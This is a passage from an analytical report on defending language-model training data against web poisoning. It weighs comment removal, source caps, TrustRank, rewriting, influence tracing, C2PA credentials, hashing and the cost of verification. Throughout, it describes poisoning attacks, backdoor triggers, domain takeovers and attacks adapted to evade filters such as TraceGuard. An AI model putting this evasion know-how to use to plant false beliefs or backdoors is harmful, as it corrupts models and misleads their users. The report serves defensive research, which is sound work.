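The auditors found defects in 68% of the documents. If a model flagged the same share, a kappa of 0.57 would mean it agreed with them on about 81% of documents, and a kappa of 0.16 would mean about 63%. A program that called every document defective would agree with them on 68%.

### Comments, snapshots and copies

Developers can also make poisoning harder without judging whether text is true. Graf and colleagues suggest three ways to do this but did not test them. One is to have the extraction program recognise user comments and either remove them or filter them separately from the main article. Removing them would close the route the team studied, so a trusted host site would no longer help the attacker.

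Removing user contributions would discard some of the web's most useful text. DCLM's classifier was trained partly on popular Reddit posts as examples of good text. A program would have to distinguish a comment under a newspaper article from an answer on a help forum, where the answer is the main content. Filtering comments separately would discard less, but a fluent false comment might still pass.

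A milder option is to give less weight to pages that accept comments from people without an account. In a sample of about 373,000 pages with comment sections, 23% accepted such comments. If attackers could use only those pages, the estimated chance of a planted comment entering the training data from a randomly chosen page would fall from 0.13% to about 0.03%. However, attackers can create accounts, and this rule would also penalise good articles for having an open comment box.

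WordPress runs 85% of the pages with comment sections in the same sample, so better WordPress defaults could also protect much of the web. Graf and colleagues suggest requiring accounts, limiting how quickly people can post, and flagging repetitive comments.

Their third proposal is to compare copies of a page from different crawls and flag those with new user comments. The same method could expose some takeovers, since a hospital's address might suddenly carry quite different text. But new comments are usually harmless, and pages change for many other reasons. About a third of the pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl had no earlier copy, so a newly forged site would not stand out from other new sites.

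Duplicate removal is already standard, and it works well against attackers who reuse their text. One home-built crawler trap reused a small pool of pages, and its 179 captures in Common Crawl contained only 55 distinct documents. But exact matching would have removed only 16 of the 525 captures from Nepenthes and Poison Fountain, which generate new text. It also misses documents that repeat the same false claim in different words.

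### Looking for groups of suspicious documents

An attacker can reword each document but usually needs many documents to teach a model the same thing. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) relies on this to search for poison in collections of images and captions. It measures how often short phrases recur and whether images with similar neighbours also have similar text. It then ranks every example in several ways and removes groups that rank as suspicious in more than one.

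Across 19 attack set-ups, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. After filtering, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time in 13 of the set-ups. But one attack still succeeded 94.0% of the time after TraceGuard had removed 91.3% of its poison.

These results do not carry over easily to web text. A false article has no paired image that can contradict it, as a false caption does. TraceGuard also missed the poison in one attack at all four poisoning rates tested below 5%, and a web attacker would normally control far less than 5% of the data. From clean data, TraceGuard removed 5–10% of examples in single-source collections and 20% in a mixed collection.

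Even the average false-alarm rate of 5.4% would discard more than 500 million of the 9.7 billion documents in Olmo 3's pretraining data after duplicate removal. If that data contained 250 poisoned documents, a filter with TraceGuard's average accuracy would discard about two million clean documents for every poisoned one it caught. It would miss four poisoned documents, which should be too few for the denial-of-service backdoor. However, TraceGuard is unlikely to be as accurate when so few documents are poisoned.

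### Limiting what one source can contribute

A source cap sets a maximum number of documents, *k*, that one website can supply. If an attacker controls several sites and site *i* has *nᵢ* pages that pass the filters, the attacker's total contribution is

sum of min(*nᵢ*, *k*) over all the sites

A cap of 1,000 pages per site would cut the Pravda network's English-language site from the roughly 40,000 pages that Common Crawl held to 1,000. It would affect few ordinary sites, since the August 2026 crawl averaged about 65 pages per registered domain. A developer would need to apply the cap after upsampling, because otherwise seven copies of each page could turn 1,000 pages into 7,000.

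Crawlers need a similar limit to escape crawler traps. When Zhang and colleagues crawled an ordinary test site, they ran out of pages after 395 requests. When they stopped crawling an Iocaine trap after 1,500 requests, they still had 5,053 addresses left to visit, and each request had added more than four new ones.

A cap on the number of pages taken from each site reduces the damage from a takeover of one large site, and imitating a trusted source does not directly raise the cap. However, an attacker can use more sites. The Pravda network had about 150, so a cap of 1,000 pages per site would allow up to 150,000 pages. Comments on thousands of unrelated websites would also stay below the cap.

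The cap would also exclude most of Wikipedia unless developers exempted it, and exempting a source makes it more valuable for an attacker to take over. On blogging services, many independent writers may share one domain. Treating them as one source would exclude some of them, while counting every subdomain separately would make new sources very easy to create. No published experiment seems to have measured how well caps prevent models from learning false claims.

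### Rewriting web text before training

Rewriting web pages with a language model can also serve as a defence. Graf and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o-mini rewrite pages in paragraphs of up to 225 words, with instructions to use high-quality English like Wikipedia's. They then checked whether different kinds of planted text survived.

| What the researchers looked for | Share of documents in which it survived |
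|---|---|
| Gibberish linked to a trigger | 1.2% |
| Word-for-word repetition linked to a trigger | 1.0% |
| Trigger for harmful answers | 6.7% |
| Harmful answer itself | 70.0% |
| Claim favouring one company over another | 65.3% |

When an attacker is trying to plant false beliefs, rewriting mainly increases the number of pages they need. They would need about 1.5 times as many to get the same number of planted claims into the training data.

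Formal prose gave facts a modest advantage in the experiments with conflicting biographies. If a developer rewrites every page in the style of an encyclopedia, a forger's formal prose loses that advantage over other pages, but badly written false posts gain the formal style too, which might help crude propaganda. Famous names and quoted experts would probably survive, because a good paraphrase keeps them. Rewriting every page with a language model is also expensive, and the model may introduce errors.

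### Trust that spreads through links

Search engines faced a similar problem more than 20 years ago. Website owners hid popular search terms in invisible text, filled web addresses with product names, and built networks of pages that linked to one another to raise their rank. These addresses were an early example of a forged signal, because search engines gave extra weight to the words in them.

Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, proposed a defence based on the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones. A person first checks a small set of sites, called seeds. Trust then spreads from the good seeds along their links, becoming weaker at each step and dividing among all the sites that a site links to. The trust score *t* of a site *p* is

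*t*(*p*) = *α* × sum of [*t*(*q*) / *ω*(*q*)] + (1 − *α*) × *d*(*p*)

The sum covers every site *q* that links to *p*, and *ω*(*q*) is the number of sites that *q* links to. The starting values *d*(*p*) add up to 1 across the seeds and are zero for every other site. The constant *α* controls how much trust passes along each link.

Suppose that a health agency is the only seed. It links only to a hospital, which links only to a patient's blog. With *α* = 0.85, the scores are:

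| Site | Calculation | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Health agency | 0.15 × 1 | 0.150 |
| Hospital | 0.85 × 0.150 | 0.128 |
| Patient's blog | 0.85 × 0.128 | 0.108 |

If the hospital linked to ten sites instead of one, the blog would get only 0.011. A fake hospital with no links from this group would get nothing, however convincing it looked.

PageRank is much easier to inflate than TrustRank because it gives every page a small starting score. If 1,000 otherwise unlinked pages each link only to one target, the target's score is 1 + 0.85 × 1,000 = 851 times that of a page with no incoming links. TrustRank gives all 1,001 pages a score of zero, unless a trusted site links to one of them.

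Gyöngyi and colleagues tested the method on 31 million sites from the AltaVista search engine. They concluded that fewer than 200 good seed sites were enough to filter spam from a significant part of the web. They also described how spammers can exploit the method by getting links from good sites, either by posting the links on unmoderated message boards or by offering something useful that other sites link to. *Topical TrustRank*, a 2006 follow-up, notes that no single method detects every kind of search spam.

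TrustRank would protect language models against forgery better than filters that judge writing style. It would do little against takeovers, since a lapsed hospital domain keeps its incoming links. Wikipedia has cited both the Pravda network and Stoner's invented championship, and those citations would also pass on some trust. If TrustRank scored whole sites, though, each citation would carry very little, because Wikipedia's trust would be split among so many links.

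Common Crawl has used harmonic centrality to prioritise its crawling since 2017, according to the trade publication Search Engine Journal. Unlike TrustRank, that score does not start from a list of trusted sites. The published pipelines for Olmo 3, FineWeb and DCLM do not include a trust score like TrustRank.

Computing such scores would take little computation compared with training a model. Common Crawl's link graph for May to July 2026 has 118 million domains and 2.8 billion links, and each round of the calculation uses each link once. The larger drawback is losing good text. In the DCLM experiments, selecting pages by PageRank produced a worse model than simple rules did, and TrustRank would also give low scores to accurate sites that few others link to.

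Wider use would also attract more manipulation. Common Crawl reported in January 2026 that search marketers were already studying its link data to understand why AI systems recommend certain domains.

### Tracing and repairing a poisoned model

If poisoned text gets past these defences, a developer first has to notice it. Standard tests may miss a false claim the model has learned, so someone may discover it only by asking about that particular subject. They must then rule out retrieval as its source.

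The developer can search the training data for phrases from the false answer. This works best when the model has memorised a passage, as Llama had with the RT article. It works poorly when the model has learned a claim from many differently worded pages, or when the developer rewrote those pages before training. Keeping the original web address with each rewritten document would let the developer trace it back to the source page.

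Another method estimates how much each document changed the answer. The earlier formula for a single training step can be extended over the whole of training:

influence of a document ≈ sum of *η* (**d** · **q**) over the steps that used it

As before, **d** is the document's gradient and *η* is the size of the step, while **q** is now the gradient for the false answer. A large positive total means the document made the answer more likely. Calculating this for every document would take roughly as much computation as training on all of them again, so developers would need to narrow the search first. The result could also mislead them, because many accurate documents on the same subject may have similar gradients. If an attacker had taken over a respected site, a reviewer who trusted its address might dismiss a high total for one of its documents.

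Finding the documents does not remove what the model learned from them. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods for repairing a trained model that require access to its parameters and a small set of clean data. To correct a false belief, that data would have to include the truth about the subject, so the developer would need to know what the attacker had planted. Even then, a correction can be incomplete. In the experiment with false capitals, later training corrected the model's answers to direct questions but not its answers in the card game that depended on the same facts.

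The surest repair is to delete the poisoned documents and retrain the model from scratch. Graf and colleagues needed about nine hours on four multi-chip servers to pretrain their 1.3-billion-parameter model. The computation grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. If the ratio of tokens to parameters stays the same, a model ten times larger would take about 100 times as long on those servers, or more than five weeks, and one with 130 billion parameters would take about ten years. Developers therefore use far more machines for large models, at a much higher cost. They would rarely retrain a model to correct one false claim, and could instead leave the documents out of the next model's training data.

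### Which honest sources lose out

Many of these defences treat unusual or poorly connected sources as risky, including honest ones. A small-town clinic's website, for example, may have few incoming links and no earlier copies in the archive. Existing filters have a similar bias. Gururangan and colleagues found that their copy of the GPT-3 filter gave higher scores to school newspapers from larger schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas. A filter that removed unusual wording to catch backdoors could add to this bias by discarding minority dialects, although none of the defence studies measured that loss.

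Deciding how strictly to filter is harder for languages with little online text. Graf and colleagues point out that an attacker may find it easier to fill a large share of the text available in such a language. Suppose that 500 false pages compete with 50,000 true ones in English but with only 500 true ones in a smaller language. Under the simple proportional formula, false answers would make up about 1% in English and 50% in the smaller language. But strict filters would also remove a larger share of the smaller language's limited text. *Blu-WERP* tested its pipeline only in English and says that other languages may need different quality classifiers.

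Relying on a short list of reputable publishers would not avoid the problem, partly because many of them no longer allow AI crawlers. Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that over 28% of C4's most actively maintained and important sources became fully restricted between 2023 and 2024.

### Defences that survive publicity

An attacker who knows how a defence works can often design text to avoid it. Li and colleagues tested this by giving attackers full knowledge of TraceGuard. In one case, changing both the images and the wording cut the share of poison TraceGuard caught to 1%. But these changes also weakened the attack, and its success rate without any defence fell from 87% to 8%. In another case, varying the wording cut detection to 13%, and the attack's success rate after filtering rose from 1.6% to 16.5%.

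In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) describe poison in fine-tuning data that survived all 11 filtering and rewriting defences they tried, though audits of the trained models sometimes detected it. Their attacker controlled the fine-tuning data, which someone who only publishes web pages does not.

An attacker who plants comments may gain little from knowing the filters. Graf and colleagues had a language model revise comments over several rounds, using the filters' results as feedback, but the comments did not survive filtering significantly more often. The filters evaluate the whole page, so this result is weaker evidence about pages that an attacker writes entirely.

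Public reports, such as the Reddit posts that Zhang and colleagues used, can help developers block known sources of poison, but they don't help against an attacker who keeps the poisoning secret.

Defences that don't depend on how the text looks are the most likely to keep working once attackers know about them. If a developer removes all comments, better-written comments will not get through. A check against a reliable medical database also remains useful, as long as attackers cannot edit the database or the papers behind it. Under TrustRank, a forger needs links from trusted sites, and under a source cap, a large campaign has to spread across more domains. Domains are cheap, however, so a cap works much better if the developer can tell that 150 of them have the same owner, and the text rarely includes ownership information.

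## Can provenance be verified for billions of pages?

Ownership is only one part of a page's provenance. Suppose a hospital's website gives a drug's maximum daily dose as 40 mg, and a developer wants to know whether to trust that figure. The developer could ask who controls the address, whether the text has changed since publication, who wrote it, and whether 40 mg is correct. With existing techniques, the developer can partly answer the first three questions but not the fourth.

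| Technique | Who controls the address? | Has the text changed? | Who wrote it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web certificate | Whoever holds the domain now, often unnamed | Only checks the transfer to the reader | No answer | No answer |
| Domain records | Sometimes name the owner | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| Content hash | No answer | Yes or no, since someone computed the hash | No answer | No answer |
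| C2PA credential | No answer | Yes or no, since signing | Can name the publisher, who may not be the author | No answer |
| Signed web archive | Records the address but not its owner | Yes or no, since capture | No answer | No answer |
| Signed dataset manifest | No answer | Yes or no, since signing | No answer | No answer |

### Certificates and domain records

A web certificate lets a browser or crawler confirm that it has reached the address it requested and that nobody altered the page on the way. It offers no protection if someone buys a hospital's lapsed domain, gets a new certificate and changes a drug dose on the site.

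The certificate also does not give the developer lasting proof. The web server and the crawler protect the page in transit with shared secret keys, so either could have produced the saved copy. The crawler's operator cannot use a recording of the connection to prove to anyone else what the hospital sent, so developers who use the archive must trust the operator's record.

Domain registration records list the company that sold the name, the date of registration and sometimes the owner. *Monthly Insights Radar* (Shabbir, 2025), a report from a company that sells domain data, found that the contact details of newly registered domains were mostly redacted. Public records would therefore rarely reveal that one organisation owns 150 websites.

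Creation dates are more useful, because a lapsed domain gets a new one when somebody registers it again. A developer could compare that date with the oldest copy of the site in Common Crawl. If the archive holds a hospital page from 2015 but the domain's creation date is 2025, the domain has probably lapsed and may have a new owner. The comparison needs little computing power, since Hugging Face hosts an index of a monthly crawl that people can search from a laptop. However, it misses domains that change owners without lapsing, and it flags domains whose owners forgot to renew and then bought them back.

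### Hashes of pages that keep changing

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any length into a string of 256 bits. Changing "40 mg" to "400 mg" in the file produces a completely different string, but so does adding a space.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" examines how often harmless changes make images fail a hash check. The researchers had the original files of CC-3M, an image dataset from 2018, and downloaded it again in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, 62% of the images still available, although the researchers had found no sign of an attack on that dataset.

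Web pages are even less stable, because many include a changing date, visitor count or list of recent headlines. A developer could hash only the main article, but extraction programs differ in which text they select. Everyone who checked the hash would need the same program, and probably the same version.

Approximate fingerprints can match two pages that differ by a small edit, even when that edit reverses a claim. Changing one word in the middle of a 500-word page alters five of its 496 overlapping five-word sequences. If no sequence repeats within either version, the two versions share 491 of 501 distinct sequences, a similarity of 0.98. At that similarity, FineWeb's formula for finding near-copies gives an almost certain match, so a page with the correct dose of a drug and a copy with a dangerous dose would count as the same page.

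A hash also needs a trusted original, which ordinary web pages lack. Even where hashes exist, people may not check them. For each of two face datasets with published hashes, the researchers examined the six most popular download scripts and found only one that checked the hashes.

### Credentials attached to text

A publisher can attach signed information to a page, so that checking it doesn't depend on a developer having recorded the page's original state. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, the BBC, Google and OpenAI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a C2PA manifest as a set of signed statements about a file's origin, its edits and any use of AI. The signer creates the signature with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If the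 file changes afterwards, the check fails.

The software that produces a file signs the manifest, and the publisher can add a second signature with a certificate in its own name (IPTC, 2026). IPTC, a standards body for the news media, keeps a list of verified news publishers, which the BBC and CBC/Radio Canada were the first to join.

A publisher's signature can expose some takeovers that a web certificate would not. Someone who bought a newspaper's lapsed domain would not get the newspaper's secret key, so a developer who expected signed articles would notice that the new ones had no valid signature. But an intruder in the newspaper's publishing system might get it to sign a false article automatically. IPTC also doesn't judge the quality or truth of what listed publishers produce, so a propaganda article signed by its real publisher would still have valid provenance.

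C2PA started mainly with images but now also covers text. The software library *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* supports the three methods in version 2.4 of the standard. A web page can include or link to its manifest in the page's code, and structured text can hold it in a comment or header block. Plain text has no such place for a manifest, so the third method uses invisible characters.

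*Embedded Metadata in "Plain" Text* (Constable and Hadley, 2026) explains how invisible characters can carry a manifest within text. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes 256 "variation selectors", which normally choose between different forms of a character. A byte also has 256 possible values, so each selector can represent one byte, and a string of them can encode any manifest and survive copying and pasting. Constable and Hadley object that this breaks Unicode's rules for variation selectors, although they accept that the recommended placement is unlikely to disrupt searches.

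Training pipelines also complicate verification because extraction programs strip the code that holds a web page's manifest. A developer would have to check the signature before extraction and store the result separately. A manifest encoded in invisible characters might survive extraction, but the signature covers the original text, so the check would fail if the program had dropped even a caption. If a language model then rewrote the page, a signature on the original could not verify the new wording.

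Few files carry credentials so far. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*, a monitoring page, reports that by July 2026 only 15 of 6,845 sampled images (0.22%) had a manifest. Thirteen passed verification, one had changed after signing, and one had an expired certificate. Four of the 15 came from IPTC's own website. Six were signed by OpenAI, more than by any other organisation, which uses credentials to mark AI-generated content. These figures cover only images, but if web pages carried credentials at the same rate, about 4.7 million pages in a monthly crawl would have them and more than 2.1 billion would not.

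The standard's security is also in dispute. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a security analysis, recommends binding timestamps securely to the content and protecting the whole file. It warns that premature adoption could lead people to trust false content and dismiss genuine content. IPTC maintains that recent versions have fixed problems in the early ones, for example by requiring secure timestamps. Timestamps would matter in training because a developer who used dates to decide which of two nearly identical texts was the original could be fooled by a forgery with a false date.

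A missing credential currently means little. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that credentials are optional, and that screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove them. IPTC hopes that people will eventually treat a missing credential as a warning. A developer who applied that rule to training data now would have to distrust nearly the whole web.

### Signed archives and dataset records

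An archive can sign pages even if their publishers do not. Webrecorder, which makes web-archiving software, has specified a format in which an archive's operator signs hashes of the captured files. If the captured hospital page lists a dose of 40 mg, the signature shows that nobody has changed the dose since the operator signed the capture. The reader still has to trust that the operator captured what the hospital published. Matching captures from two independent archives would be stronger evidence.

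Signing file hashes is practical for a full web crawl. Common Crawl distributed the complete page records of its August 2026 crawl in 100,000 compressed files, so a signed list of 100,000 hashes, one per file, could cover all 2.14 billion pages.

Developers can protect their own datasets in a similar way. The NSA recommends signing the original data and every revision, and recording changes in a ledger that allows additions but no deletions or edits. Before each training run, the developer should check the database's certificate and stop if the check fails.

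A developer can use a hash tree to cover a whole collection with one signature instead of signing every document. The developer hashes each document, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash remains, then signs that hash. Changing any document changes the final hash, so the signature no longer matches. Proving that one document belongs to a collection of 2.14 billion takes only 31 other hashes, or about a kilobyte of data, because 2³¹ is just over 2.14 billion.

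Such a manifest protects against an employee or intruder who changes the data after collection, but not against a page that was already false when the crawler collected it. It would still help with clean-up, since a developer who discovered a poisoned page could find out which datasets contained it.

Many datasets lack far simpler records, such as a correct licence. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2023) traced the sources, creators and licences of more than 1,800 text datasets, most of them for fine-tuning. On popular hosting sites, they found licence omission rates above 70% and error rates above 50%.

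The group's later 2024 audit of nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets suggests that records get lost when people repackage content without passing its terms along. Fewer than a third of the datasets had restrictive licences, but more than 80% of the source content in widely used datasets carried non-commercial restrictions.

These audits covered licences and attribution, not poisoned text. Still, the datasets were much smaller than a web crawl and usually had identifiable creators. If their records are this poor, developers can hardly expect good ones for anonymous web pages.

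### What it would cost to check a crawl

Common Crawl's November 2026 crawl contains 2.2 billion pages. The following estimates use the slightly smaller August crawl because its announcement also gives the number of registered domains, 33.1 million.

Suppose one processor core can hash 500 megabytes or check 10,000 signatures per second. Hashing the crawl's 360 tebibytes of uncompressed content would take about 220 core-hours, and checking one signature per page would take another 60. A server with 100 cores could do both in about three hours, not counting downloading and unpacking the files. Retrieving every domain's registration record at 100 lookups per second would take four days, if the registries allowed that many requests.

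Automatic checks are therefore cheap, but finding out who is really behind a website often takes a person, which costs much more. The next table assumes that a person takes five minutes to check a page and 30 minutes to check a domain, costs $30 an hour, and works 1,800 hours a year.

| What people check | Number | Working years | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every page | 2.14 billion | 99,000 | $5.4 billion |
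| Every registered domain | 33.1 million | 9,200 | $500 million |
| The 100,000 largest domains | 100,000 | 28 | $1.5 million |
| The 10,000 largest domains | 10,000 | 2.8 | $150,000 |

The last two rows look feasible, but their value depends on how much text the largest domains supply. If a domain's size were inversely proportional to its rank, so that the second-largest had half as many pages as the largest, the top 10,000 would supply about 55% of the crawl. But the largest domain would supply 5.6%, or about 120 million pages, which seems far too many because highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented in Common Crawl. If size fell more slowly with rank and the largest domain supplied 0.1%, the top 10,000 would supply only about 6% and the top 100,000 about 14%.

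A developer could get more from the same effort by ranking sources by their weight in training, which is the amount of text multiplied by the number of repetitions. In the earlier illustration based on Olmo 3's example curve, the top 5% of the text made up 35% of the training text, counting repetitions. Five per cent of Olmo 3's 9.7 billion deduplicated documents is still 485 million, so people would have to check them by domain, starting with the largest contributors.

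### False alarms when poison is rare

Even a fairly accurate check produces mostly false alarms when very few pages are poisoned. Let *p* be the poisoned share of pages, *t* the share of poisoned pages that the check catches, and *f* the share of honest pages that it wrongly flags. Then

share of flags that are correct = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose that the crawl contains 40,000 poisoned pages, or one page in 53,500. This is a realistic rate, about equal to the number of English-language Pravda articles that DFRLab counted in the whole archive. If the check catches 95% of the poisoned pages and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, it flags 38,000 poisoned pages and 21.4 million honest ones. About one flag in 560 is correct, and reviewing all the flags at five minutes each would take almost 1,000 working years. For half the flags to be correct, the check could wrongly flag no more than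 about one honest page in 56,000.

Reviewing flagged domains instead of pages would take a tenth of the effort. A check with the same accuracy would find about 142 of the Pravda network's 150 sites and wrongly flag 331,000 honest domains. A smaller proportion of its flags would be correct, but reviewing them would take about 92 working years and cost $5 million.

A developer might skip the review and discard everything flagged. Losing 1% of a crawl is a tolerable reduction in quantity, since pipelines already discard most of it. But like other defences, a provenance check would disproportionately remove small and new websites, some of which hold the only good information on a local or specialised subject.

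### How far verification can scale

Provenance checks are more feasible at this scale than the number of pages suggests, because computers can check hashes, signatures and registration dates for every page, leaving people to investigate the sources with the most weight. Developers can also license text directly from publishers, so they know who supplied it. Licensing may become more common anyway, because many reputable websites now block AI crawlers. Registries of known works could also help, but their coverage may be small. Common Crawl has reported on one that lists 6.5 million openly licensed works by codes calculated from their content, which would cover only 0.3% of a monthly crawl even if each work were a page in it.

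Developers could also keep unverified pages but show each one to the model only once, reserving the six extra copies for pages from verified sources. A poisoned page that scored well on style would then lose most of the weight it could gain from upsampling. But if few good pages had verified sources, developers would also lose most of the benefit of repeating high-quality text.

Older text is harder to verify. Olmo 3 used crawls up to the end of 2024, and hardly any of those pages can have carried text credentials. Publishers could sign their back catalogues now, but many old websites no longer have an owner. But an attacker today can't add a page to a 2015 crawl if the archive's hashes are intact. Hashing old archives soon would therefore preserve a large body of text written before anyone had much reason to poison language models.

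Comments and paid content pose a different problem, because the address and the publisher's signature can both be genuine even though someone else wrote the words. If a newspaper signed its whole page, the signature would cover the comments too, but if it signed only the article, a developer could separate the two. Even that might not help with press releases, because the publisher has chosen to accept the text. Besides the Chinese state broadcaster's release, the Llama model that DFRLab tested could reproduce phone numbers and addresses from other companies' announcements. To judge such text, a developer would need to know who had paid for it.

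Small publishers would find identity certificates hardest to afford. IPTC says a certificate that supports a publisher's signature costs hundreds to low thousands of dollars or euros a year, and that changing the publishing system is a larger effort. At $300 each, certificates for all 33.1 million domains in the August crawl would cost $9.9 billion a year. Issuers could make them free and automatic, as some have done with web certificates, but they would then probably prove only control of a domain. A publisher's signature would lose the identity check that made it useful against takeovers.

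Verification seems feasible for archives, licensed collections and perhaps the few thousand most heavily weighted sources. For the rest of the web, developers can automatically check that a page hasn't changed since capture and that its domain hasn't recently lapsed, but they will seldom know who wrote the page. This matters less for most current pipelines, whose filters favour good sources only slightly, than it would for a developer who repeated or labelled pages according to their publisher.

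### What official bodies advise and require

The NSA's 2025 guidance with its US and foreign partners makes the strongest recommendations for provenance checks. It advises organisations to use hashes, signed ledgers and content credentials, and to consider requiring suppliers to certify that their data and models contain no known compromised data. It also advises organisations that lack the resources to check web-crawled datasets not to use them until "some sort of trust infrastructure" exists. It acknowledges that prescribing exact methods for filtering malicious data is currently impractical.

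For web-crawled data, the guidance also recommends relying on agreement between sources, such as trusting a picture's caption only if the two appear together on many websites. This makes an attack harder for someone with one site, but the Pravda network could pass such a test by republishing an article across its 150 sites. The guidance also suggests adding clean data to outnumber poisoned examples. That should help when the clean text contradicts a false claim, but it would do little against a backdoor, whose success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share.

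The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template, issued in July 2025, asks larger companies to list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content. If a company scraped as many domains as the August crawl, its list would have about 3.3 million names. Such a list could help outsiders spot a known propaganda site, but the developer does not have to verify who owns the domains or what their pages contain. The Act also requires high-risk AI systems to include measures against data poisoning where appropriate, but it does not specify checks on individual pages.

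*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a voluntary taxonomy of attacks and defences from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), suggests that dataset providers publish hashes and that downloaders check them, so that someone who hijacks a domain can't insert new material. Several image datasets already support this defence, but it does little for ordinary web pages.
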